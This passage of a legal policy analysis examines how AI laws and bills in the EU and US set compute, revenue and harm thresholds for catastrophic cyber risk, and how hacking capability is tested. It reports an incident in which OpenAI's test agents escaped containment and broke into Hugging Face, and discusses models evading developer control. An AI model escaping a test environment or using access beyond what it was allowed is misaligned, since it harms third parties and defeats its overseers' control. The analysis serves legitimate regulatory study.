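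Whether the law covers the testing agent depends on small differences in wording. The agent uses the same techniques as an intruder, so a ban on tools "primarily useful" for breaking in would cover it, but a ban on tools for breaking in without authorisation might not. The legal position can also change over time, as it did with ARTEX. Under the German court's reading, criminal use by others would not have turned a program published for authorised testing into a criminal tool. The risk of committing the British offence would have grown as the developer learned who was using ARTEX, because the developer could then have been offering it in the belief that it was likely to be used for crime.

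None of the tests clearly covers mainstream assistants, and making them more capable hardly changes this. A word like "primarily" compares a product's uses with one another and does not measure how much harm the product could do. If an assistant learned to write working exploits for every pump controller in the country, its primary purpose would stay the same as long as most of its users still wanted help with e-mail and spreadsheets. The same test would cover a clumsy program that somebody wrote only to steal passwords. The more a product can do besides hacking, the less legal risk its developer faces, which is an odd result for a law meant to limit dangerous capability.

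Section 1201 comes a little closer, since it covers a component or part of a product as well as the whole. A prosecutor under a similar hacking law might argue that the assistant's ability to write exploits is such a part. But that ability came from general training, along with the assistant's other abilities, and nobody designed it separately. The argument would be stronger against a developer who had trained a model specially to write exploits, although that developer could answer that defenders need exploits too. Only a broad reading of "likely" in the British section, or the condition on type in the general-purpose criterion, would give a court much reason to consider what the assistant can do.

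### Is it right to let the assistant through?

Supporters of purpose tests can argue that this result is correct, because millions use the assistant for lawful work and the person who decides to attack a hospital with it deserves the blame. The complaints in Germany show that, under a test of suitability, lecturers could no longer safely teach with nmap and testers would have to do without many of their ordinary tools. The Chaos Computer Club reported that even the narrower wording caused great uncertainty among companies and researchers before the court explained it. The club also thought that the section did little to keep tools from criminals, who could get them from abroad.

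But the same evidence can count against purpose tests, because they offer little protection if they mostly worry honest people and hardly affect criminals. Attackers also don't need a product made for crime. The Monterrey intruder and the people who misused ARTEX relied on general models, which a ban on crime chatbots would have left available. A court can order a copyright infringer to pay for the losses, but imprisoning an attacker does not restore a hospital's systems in time for the patients who needed them, and the attacker may be in a country that refuses to hand over suspects.

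Purpose tests also do not cover an AI that attacks without being told to. The American statute applies only to someone who knowingly accesses a computer without authorisation, and according to published accounts, nobody at OpenAI knew its agents had broken into Hugging Face until the intrusion was over. The tool offences would not apply either, because OpenAI was running the models to measure their abilities, not to commit a crime. Even the general-purpose criterion would probably treat such testing as a permitted purpose.

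Hugging Face might be able to sue for negligence, and a court would then consider whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care to contain the agents. That claim does not depend on anybody's purpose, but it too can be brought only after the damage is done. To prevent such an incident, a legislature could require developers to isolate certain models securely before testing them. It would have to identify those models by something other than purpose, such as their size or what they can do.

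## Can training compute or company size mark the line?

A law that requires developers to isolate a model before testing it has to specify which models it covers before anyone knows what they can do. One of the few facts available that early is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The main laws on frontier AI in Europe and the United States all use this number, and the American ones also use the developer's revenue or spending.

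### Four laws and a bill

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has placed extra duties, such as testing for serious risks and protecting the model against theft, on general-purpose models "with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

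LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. Its compute threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26. Anyone who trains a model above that threshold must publish basic information about it and report serious safety incidents. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but thought it too unspecific. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that in March 2026 she signed amendments aligning it with California's law from 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in July with a law that takes effect on the same day. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says this law goes further than the other two by requiring annual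 independent audits. A Utah bill with the same compute and revenue thresholds died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in Congress on 23 July 2026, and it was referred to two House committees that day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026), but there is no sign of a hearing or a vote since. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is already rewriting the bill and may go on without Obernolte. The July text would stop states from adding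 their own duties in the same area, but an outline Trahan released on 19 November would let more protective state laws survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). A state could then presumably keep or adopt a lower compute threshold than the federal one.

| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Model threshold | Company threshold for heavier duties |
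|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 operations, rebuttable | None |
| California SB 53 | In force | 10^26 operations | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year |
| New York RAISE Act | Amended version takes effect 1 January 2027 | 10^26 operations | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 | 10^26 operations | Same as California |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee | 10^26 operations | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in three years; a higher tier at $5 billion and $10 billion |

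The numbers in the table determine whether the American texts cover a model. The texts' definitions of catastrophic risk affect what a company must plan for and report.

### Working out a model's training compute

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model's parameters are mainly its weights, and a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per parameter. Many recent models use only some of their weights for any one token, and for those models only the "active" parameters count.

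Take a model with 200 billion active parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations

At 2.4 × 10^25 operations, the assistant's training compute is more than twice the European threshold and about a quarter of the American one. Doubling both the parameters and the tokens would raise it to 9.6 × 10^25, still just under the American threshold. So the same assistant can count as a model with systemic risk under EU law and fall outside California's frontier law, even though its ability to attack a water system is the same in both places.

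If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the example run costs about $33 million and a run at the American threshold costs about $140 million. These estimates exclude salaries, failed experiments and data, which can cost far more than the final run.

### What happens to a fixed line as training gets cheaper

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computation. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, in about sixteen months the example model's 2.4 × 10^25 operations would be enough to match a model trained today at the American threshold of 10^26. After about 27 months, training at the European threshold would be enough. The estimate is rough, with a likely range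 of five to fourteen months per halving, so the sixteen months could be anywhere from ten months to nearly two and a half years. It is also based on how well models predict text, not how well they hack. But it leaves out most of what developers have since gained from post-training, so it probably understates recent progress.

Meanwhile, the largest developers use more compute for each training run, so more models cross the threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three state laws as setting standards for "the most powerful AI systems in the world". If the threshold stays at 10^26, the laws will in time also cover ordinary products well behind the frontier. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more unremarkable models, while missing smaller ones with abilities that once required a huge training run.

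Legislators have mostly prepared for the first problem. Under the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "may by regulation increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but nothing in the bill allows the Under Secretary to lower them. This is hard to reconcile with the bill's own criteria, under which the Under Secretary is to set each threshold to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, allowing for advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency. Those advances are a reason to lower a compute threshold. If a model trained with 10^25 operations turned out to be able to shut down a power grid, the Under Secretary would have to ask Congress for a new law to lower the threshold enough to cover it.

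A power only to raise the threshold does assure small companies and universities that an agency will not extend the law to them on its own. But the European Commission can amend its threshold in either direction, and must do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the legislature every year, starting by January 2027. Under Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.14* (2025), the aim of those recommendations is to keep the definition on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". As the frontier advances, that aim also favors a higher threshold, even if older models remain just as dangerous. A related bill in the Illinois General Assembly includes a finding that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that more legislation may be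 needed then.

### Four ways to gain hacking ability without crossing the line

Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, takes very little computation. Training the example model on another billion tokens of exploits and explanations would take 1.2 × 10^21 operations, one part in 20,000 of the original run. The American definitions add fine-tuning to the total, so a frontier model stays a frontier model after its developer fine-tunes it, but they leave a gap when someone else does the fine-tuning. In the text of SB 53 reproduced by Counsel Stack, a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, the full amount of computing power. Somebody who downloads an open-weight model and retrains it for break-ins, as the seller of a crime chatbot might, is therefore not a frontier developer. Similarly, the European Commission's guidelines generally treat a company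 that modifies another's model as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original compute.

Distillation trains a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher". Suppose a student with 10 billion parameters learns from 5 trillion tokens that the example model wrote. Training the student takes 3 × 10^23 operations. Writing the tokens takes about 2 × 10^24, which is less than training the teacher on them would take, because the teacher doesn't adjust its weights as it writes. Under the AI Act's recitals, generating such synthetic data counts towards the total, but the sum is still less than a quarter of the European threshold. The student will usually be worse than its teacher overall, though it can come close on a narrow task.

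Under the original RAISE Act, as the New York State Senate printed it, a model distilled from a frontier model was also a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million. The replacement text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has no such clause. It counts modifications that a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". A prosecutor could argue that a student is a modified teacher, but it is more natural to call it a new model. Even the old clause would have missed the student above, which would cost about $3.2 million at the prices assumed earlier. Still, the clause depended partly on where a model's abilities came from, which seems a better guide to what a distilled model can do than the size of its own training run.

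None of the thresholds include the computation used to run a model after training. This computation matters more in hacking than in most work, because an attacker can usually tell at once whether an exploit has worked and try again if it has not. If the example model writes a million tokens per attempt, each attempt takes about 4 × 10^17 operations. A thousand attempts take 4 × 10^20, which is one part in 60,000 of the training run. The purpose-built harnesses that let weaker models find vulnerabilities rely on this kind of repetition. Two users of the same model can therefore have very different offensive capabilities, depending on their budget and software, even though the model's training compute is the same for both.

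Small specialised models may also fall outside the laws' definitions. The American laws cover only "foundation models", which must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A model trained from the start on nothing but exploits and network traffic would not meet that definition, however much compute went into it. The AI Act's systemic-risk rules likewise apply only to general-purpose models. This gap is odd in laws that list autonomous cyberattacks among the dangers they address, but it probably matters less at present than the wording suggests, since most of the skill of today's hacking agents comes from broad training in language and code.

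DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. The cheap DeepSeek Flash models that criminals often used with ARTEX are newer, but may well be under the American threshold too. The criminals' success shows that intruders can do a good deal of harm without a model trained with the most compute. It does not prove that a model of this size could help disable a power grid, because they mostly exploited old weaknesses.

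### A cheap first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds can accept most of this. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute as an initial filter for selecting models to examine more closely, not as a measure of danger. A developer knows the planned number of parameters and tokens before training begins, and can work out with simple arithmetic whether the law will apply. A test of hacking skill has to wait until there is a model to test, and its result depends on who runs it and how hard they try. California's yearly review is to favour simple definitions that developers can apply early and outsiders can verify. A compute threshold is simple and can be applied early. Verification is harder, but the owner of the data centre at least knows how many chips a customer used and for how long.

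The defence also depends on the consequences of crossing the line. Under SB 53, the developer of a harmless large model has to publish some documents and report incidents, which costs little compared with a $140 million training run. Wrongly including that model would cost the developer far more if crossing the line led to a ban or a long wait for a licence.

If officials examine only the models above a threshold, nobody is obliged to look for dangerous ones below it. This is especially a problem in the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, that power applies to frontier models. A distilled model trained with under 10^26 operations would be exempt from the emergency order as well as the paperwork, even if tests had shown it to be dangerous.

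The AI Act lets the Commission correct both kinds of error. A provider whose model exceeds the 10^25 threshold can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk by showing from the model's capabilities that it does not present such risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). If the Commission is not persuaded, the model keeps its classification. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Under Article 52 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya, *Article 52*), it uses the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, results on benchmarks, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use, and its number of business and private users.

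With these additions, compute only determines who must bring evidence first. The provider must show that a model above the line is safe enough to leave the class, and the Commission must show that a model below it belongs there. This gives developers less certainty, since a small developer can no longer rule out the heavier duties from its compute total alone. The Commission must also know that a model exists before it can designate it. It could hardly designate a distilled hacking model that a criminal group keeps to itself, and the group would ignore the decision anyway.

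### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating companies rather than individual models. The law would apply to a small number of companies that spend very large sums on AI research and development, and would cover how each company conducts that work as a whole. Financial regulators already supervise banks this way, overseeing an institution's controls and staff without waiting for it to make a dangerous loan. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a threshold for individual models quickly becomes outdated as training methods change, and that some of the risk comes from factors that can't be judged by any one model's size, such as how well a company guards its research or how it uses its models internally.

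Basing duties on company size has advantages for cyber risk. A large developer could not escape its duties by distilling a hacking model down to a tenth of its size, because the duties would depend on the size of the company. The rules could also cover harnesses and testing arrangements. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the immediate failure was in the containment of a test. A duty on the company to contain its tests would have applied regardless of the size of the models involved.

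New York originally based its definition of a large developer on compute, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment replaced this with California's revenue test. Revenue is easy to audit but a poor measure of research, because a laboratory can raise billions from investors before it has anything to sell. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this the "Ilya loophole", apparently after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence did just that. It credits the FRONTIER Act with closing the loophole by requiring anyone who trains a model above the compute line, whatever their revenue, to publish a report on the model and disclose incidents.

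That is true only of the lightest duties. A developer counts as "large", and so must have a safety framework and an annual audit, only if it both spends at least $1 billion on AI and takes in more than $50 million over 36 months. A laboratory that spent $3 billion and earned nothing would need neither. Developers in the "very large" tier, about five companies by the same commentary's estimate, must also undergo continuing assessment by a licensed outside body. The bill also keeps a compute threshold for coverage. A company that spent $10 billion on many models, each trained with slightly less than 10^26 operations, would not be a frontier developer, though Ball and Ramakrishnan's scheme would cover it.

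Their scheme has the opposite weakness because it leaves out small firms and individuals. The crime chatbot's seller spends almost nothing, and a small start-up might build an excellent exploit-writing agent on someone else's open-weight model. A spending test can also cover firms that pose no such threat, such as a carmaker with a large budget for self-driving software, unless the law limits the kind of AI that counts, which brings back part of the problem of defining models.

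A rule for whole companies also groups a company's letter-drafting assistant with its unreleased model that can break into a network. This may be sensible for duties that concern the business, such as protecting weights from theft or reporting incidents, but it does not help an official decide whether the public may use a particular model. The law would still need a way to identify the models that require stricter handling, and a company's revenue and spending do not show which ones those are.

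## How do current laws and bills describe the danger?

The American laws on frontier AI set size thresholds and also describe the harm that legislators want to prevent. Several bills in Congress set no compute threshold and depend much more on how they describe the harm, so a few words can determine whether an attack on a water system counts as such a harm.

### More than 50 people or $1 billion

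California's SB 53, in the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to harm on a very large scale. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. In that incident the model must also do at least one of the following:

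- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or do what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three definitions "virtually identical".

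California's legislators changed the bill's wording as it advanced. An early analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a threshold of more than 100 deaths, while the final law sets it at 50 deaths or serious injuries. The committee's later *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025) lists changes that addressed opponents' concerns. One change merged the definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk, so the law has no separate term for what a model can do.

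Because the definition concerns a risk, it can apply before anybody is hurt. The money test counts only property. SB 53 includes intangible property, so destroyed data might qualify, but wages and sales lost during a blackout probably do not. A blackout could cost a region several billion dollars and damage little property, although a long one might well injure more than 50 people.

### Who has to direct the attack

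SB 53's clause on help with weapons does not mention hacking. The law covers cyberattacks only in its clause on conduct without meaningful human oversight. If a person chooses the targets, gives the orders and has an assistant write the exploits, the attack falls outside that clause, however much harm it does. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) describes the law as covering "autonomous criminal activity such as cyberattacks". It also notes that several companies had found people using their models for offensive cyberattacks that year.

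The law also does not specify whose oversight counts. On a plain reading, a criminal's own supervision is enough, so an attack falls outside the definition if the intruder checks every command, as the one in Monterrey may have done. A court might hold that "meaningful" oversight has to come from somebody trying to prevent harm, but the text does not require this. It is also unclear whether a criminal who gives an agent a hundred targets in the evening and reads the results the next morning counts as overseeing it.

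The minimum harm in the definition already excludes everyday programming. A clause on help with cyberattacks would apply only where that help could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage. This weakens one reasonable argument for leaving human attackers out, which is that programmers often ask for help with code, whereas hardly anybody has a legitimate need for expert help with a nerve agent. Another argument for leaving them out is that computer-crime law already punishes them.

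Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists cyber risk among four catastrophic risks that the law should address, and mentions hospitals and the energy grid. But the company's policy framework (Anthropic, 2026) recommends a definition in line with SB 53. If Congress copied SB 53's clauses exactly, the law would not cover a person who used a model to shut down the grid. A Senate bill may leave out more. Semafor reported that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were still drafting it, and Cruz described it as addressing "biological or nuclear threats".

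The FRONTIER Act, in the text before the US House of Representatives, partly fills the gap by adding "cyber weapon" to the list of weapons, so a model's help to a human attacker can count. The bill also replaces the requirement that the help be "expert-level" with a requirement that it be "not publicly available".

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act also differ on accidents. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, no human directed the attack, so it probably met the condition about oversight, but the damage was far below the minimum. Both texts also require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include loss of control of a frontier model. SB 53 counts loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, while the FRONTIER Act has no such condition. If the models were large enough and their escape was a loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report it under the federal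 bill, but not on that ground in California.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has a lower minimum of 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damages, but only for conduct "unintended by a developer or operator". According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled OpenAI hack raises alarms*, the bill appeared days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The bill might not cover a repeat of that attack, because it exempts "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could say it was running a structured test. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents reached the internet.

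### When a rival model gives the same answer

SB 53 does not count risks from information that people can already get in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". The New York and Illinois laws and the FRONTIER Act have the same exclusion. For example, if an assistant explains how to override a controller's pressure limit and the manufacturer's online manual contains the same explanation, the developer can leave that risk out of its assessment. The risk still counts if the only other source is a rival's chatbot.

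Without the words about foundation models, any developer could escape the definition by pointing to its competitors. Once one company carelessly released an open-weight model, the law would no longer cover the risk from information that model provided, even if other developers' models provided it too. But the words also make a developer responsible for a risk that might not shrink if it withdrew its model, because an attacker could switch to a rival's, as Stamos argued about the June restrictions.

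The FRONTIER Act may let a developer excuse its model's help with a cyber weapon by pointing to a free, downloadable model that gives the same help. The bill's clause on weapons covers only help that is "not publicly available", and the developer could argue that the downloadable model makes the help public. A separate exclusion in the bill blocks this excuse with wording about foundation models, but the clause on weapons has no such wording. If the help never meets the clause's definition, the exclusion is irrelevant. The government would answer that Congress cannot have meant to block the excuse in one paragraph and allow it in another. Courts often presume that different wording has a different meaning, which favours the developer. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan does not settle the matter, because it shortens the exclusion to "publicly accessible information" and leaves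 out the part about foundation models. Congress could fix the problem by repeating that part in the clause on weapons.

It is also uncertain how similar the public version must be. The Monterrey intruder's attack software used published methods, but nobody had published the working code, so the exclusion probably would not cover that code. The exclusion also may not cover an agent's actions, such as running commands on someone's server, because it applies to information that a model outputs.

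### Descriptions without a minimum harm

Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require developers of designated models to tell the Commerce Department within seven days about capabilities that could "materially enable or accelerate offensive cyber operations" against important software, industrial systems or critical infrastructure. The scale, speed or sophistication must be enough to pose serious risks to national security or public safety, but the bill sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount. Its examples include discovering, exploiting and chaining vulnerabilities, which defenders also do.

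In one respect the bill is stricter about hacking than about weapons of mass destruction. A capability that helps with chemical or nuclear weapons is reportable only if it gives "uplift" to people who would not otherwise have that ability. The hacking clause has no such condition, so it also covers a model that makes expert attackers faster. The bill also includes near misses, where harm was reasonably likely and something other than the developer's safeguards prevented it. The Monterrey case might qualify, since Claude's passwords did not work.

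This broad definition would probably cover every leading assistant that writes code well. However, the developer only has to send a report, and with some exceptions the government may not use the report to regulate or penalise the developer. Failing to report could cost the developer up to $2 million a day.

Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would impose a heavier duty by requiring providers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. Violations would carry penalties of at least $100,000 a day. The bill defines a frontier model as one that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, national economic security, or public health or safety. The definition does not mention hacking,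 and a new federal board would work out which abilities qualify. Because the definition depends on the risk of the task, regardless of who performs it, a model that excels at finding flaws in power-grid software would probably qualify even if only engineers used it.

Representative Bob Latta proposed an amendment whose wording comes closer to describing the physical damage. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would exempt AI companies from antitrust law when they share information about certain security risks, including the potential for AI to cause disruption or "loss of operational control over critical infrastructure". The effect on security, the national economy, or national public health or safety must be "significant", a lower standard than the "debilitating" impact in the 2001 definition of critical infrastructure. The amendment would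 also let companies agree to delay a release if they first notify the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission. Because it only permits cooperation, a broad reading would not impose duties on developers.

The EU's Code of Practice, which companies may follow to meet their duties under the AI Act, also sets no numerical minimum for hacking. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists "cyber offence" among four risks that providers of the most advanced models must assess, and defines it as the risk of enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including on critical infrastructure. This includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increasing the damage they can do. Unlike SB 53, the Code does not distinguish between a model that advises an attacker and one that acts alone. But a risk is systemic only if it also has a significant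 impact on the EU market and can spread at scale, so a model that only helps with petty break-ins would not present a systemic risk.

### Materially

Almost all these texts use "material" or "materially", and whether an AI's help counts as material depends on what it is compared with. For example, an attacker might need 30 days to break into a utility with a search engine and ordinary tools, 10 days with a free open-weight model, and 8 days with a new assistant. The assistant saves 22 days (73%) compared with the search engine and ordinary tools, which is surely a material acceleration, but it saves only two days (20%) compared with the free model, which may not be.

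SB 53 partly settles which baseline to compare a model against, since its exclusion for public information does not count information available only from other foundation models. Moran's bill has no baseline. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill on military contractors, covers "materially increased capability for cyber offense" that a contractor has not already disclosed to the Defense Department. The natural baseline there is what the department already knows about the model, so a contractor would not have to report a dangerous ability again if the department had known about it for a year.

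SB 53 also requires the risk to be "material" but doesn't say how probable a disaster must be to qualify. A company might dismiss a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster that a regulator would take very seriously. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* points out that employees who want to raise an alarm would have to show that a risk is foreseeable and material, as well as large enough.

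### Serious

A "serious" risk can be one that is likely or one that would do great damage. A 1% chance of losing a regional power grid might be serious, and so might the near-certainty of a hundred small ransomware attacks. Neither Moran's bill nor Warner's explains how to compare such risks. The EU Code is better because it refers readers to both the probability and the severity of the harm in cases of doubt, but they must still judge how to weigh the two.

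SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count injured people only if they have a "serious injury," a term neither defines. If contaminated water made 2,000 people ill for three days, a lawyer could argue that none of them had a serious injury.

### Could be modified

Read literally, Warner's phrase covers every model, because enough further training can turn a weak model into a strong one. The phrase needs a limit on the cost or effort of modification. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 used a very similar phrase but had "easily" before "modified", a word Warner's bill omits. The bill's board must decide which abilities count as high performance, but not how much modification to allow for.

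The phrase usefully prevents a developer from avoiding the definition by training a model to refuse attacks, since anyone who obtains the weights may be able to train the refusals away. The EU Code addresses the same problem more precisely by including the most advanced versions of a model with few or no safeguards. Moran's bill addresses it by making a person who substantially modifies a designated model responsible for reporting if the modification brings the model over the Commerce Department's threshold. That puts the duty on someone who knows what the modification did, although a criminal who fine-tunes a downloaded model is unlikely to report it.

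### Cyber weapon

Neither the FRONTIER Act nor Latta's amendment defines "cyber weapon." Malware written to interfere with water treatment, such as ZionSiphon, would fit almost any definition. It is less clear whether the term covers an exploit for a login page or a testing agent such as ARTEX. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password and switches off the pumps may not have used a cyber weapon.

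Courts often interpret a word in a list by the words around it, and next to "nuclear" the term suggests something that can do mass harm. A broader reading, covering any code made for an attack, would cause few problems in the FRONTIER Act, because the bill requires mass harm separately. The bill also refers to help in the "development or release" of a weapon, which fits releasing a virus or a gas better than typing commands into a pump controller. If Congress wants to cover a person who types such commands, "assistance with a cyberattack" would be clearer.

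### A town without water

Suppose a criminal with little technical training subscribes to a mainstream assistant whose developer exceeds every size threshold. Over two weeks the assistant explains a water utility's software, writes an exploit for a flaw in it and helps the criminal get from the office network to the pump controllers. The criminal gives every order. The pumps fail, and a town of 60,000 has no running water for eight days. Nobody dies or suffers a serious injury. The attack costs $40 million, of which $5 million is for new pumps and the rest is lost business, bottled water and overtime.

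| Text | Does it cover the attack? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws | No | Damage too small, and a person directed the attack |
| FRONTIER Act | No, though it may cover the risk of a larger one | Damage too small |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No | Under $100 million, and the user intended it |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Probably | The capability is reportable whatever the damage |
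| Secure A.I. Development Act | Depends on the board's criteria | The definition concerns the model's abilities |
| Latta amendment | Uncertain | Pumps lost, but perhaps no national effect |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably, as a risk to assess | The model helped an unskilled attacker |

SB 53 would not cover the attack, because the agent did not do everything without supervision and because $5 million in property damage is only half a percent of the law's $1 billion minimum. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would still have to consider what the same help could do elsewhere. If other utilities use the same software, 26 such attacks would cost $1.04 billion, but only $130 million would be property damage. To reach SB 53's minimum through pump damage alone, attackers would have to hit more than 200 towns, and a court would have to treat the whole campaign as a single incident. With so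 many towns lacking water, more than 50 people would probably be seriously injured long before the damage reached $1 billion.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an assistant whose risk is above the minimum could still be released, because the bill treats mitigation as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assistant with millions of users has far larger benefits to weigh against that risk than a specialised hacking tool does. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill lets companies make this judgment themselves when they decide whether to release a model.

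Moran's bill would probably have required a report before the attack, as soon as the developer knew what the assistant could do. If Warner's board had set criteria that covered the assistant, the National Security Agency would have had access to it at least three weeks before release. The attack might later have been added to a voluntary database of "safety incidents", which Warner's bill defines broadly enough to include events that increase the risk to health or property.

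Latta's wording describes the stopped pumps well, but losing one town's water may not have a significant effect on "national public health or safety". If the town were in Europe, the developer might also have to report the attack as a serious incident. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives a two-day deadline when a model has led to a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. That deadline probably would not apply here, because the water came back after eight days.

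Supporters of the $1 billion minimum can argue that SB 53 is meant for disasters and that the police can deal with this criminal. A $40 million minimum would also cover many ordinary ransomware attacks. But attacks on single towns and hospitals are much of what lawmakers say they fear. Under the state laws, a developer could learn of this attack without having to report it. A legislature could require a report whenever a model helps somebody stop a public water supply, and keep the $1 billion minimum for decisions to suspend a model.

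## Can tests measure whether a model is dangerous enough?

Whether the Moran and Warner bills apply to a model depends on what it can do, so somebody would have to measure its abilities. Researchers have tested the hacking ability of AI models for several years, mostly to track their progress. A test that decides whether a company needs permission to release a product has to meet a higher standard, because the company will dispute the result.

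### Puzzles, exploits and simulated networks

The simplest test is a set of questions about computer security, which a program can mark. But a model may be able to explain an attack without being able to carry one out, so evaluators now give models tools and a target.

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, a format from hacking competitions, the model must exploit a weakness in the target to get a hidden string of characters. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has 95 such tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. But each puzzle tests a few skills in isolation, while a real intrusion can take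 dozens of steps.

Other tests use flaws in real software. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and records how far it gets towards a complete exploit. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the model a score of 32% on ExploitBench. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

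Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the test's answers in training, a problem known as contamination, so it built a second set from 20 more recently disclosed V8 flaws. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it found new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, describes a similar result against a widely used database program. A model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody had found, so finding one is strong evidence of ability. But a regulator cannot easily repeat such a test on the next model, because the software's makers may have fixed the flaws by then.

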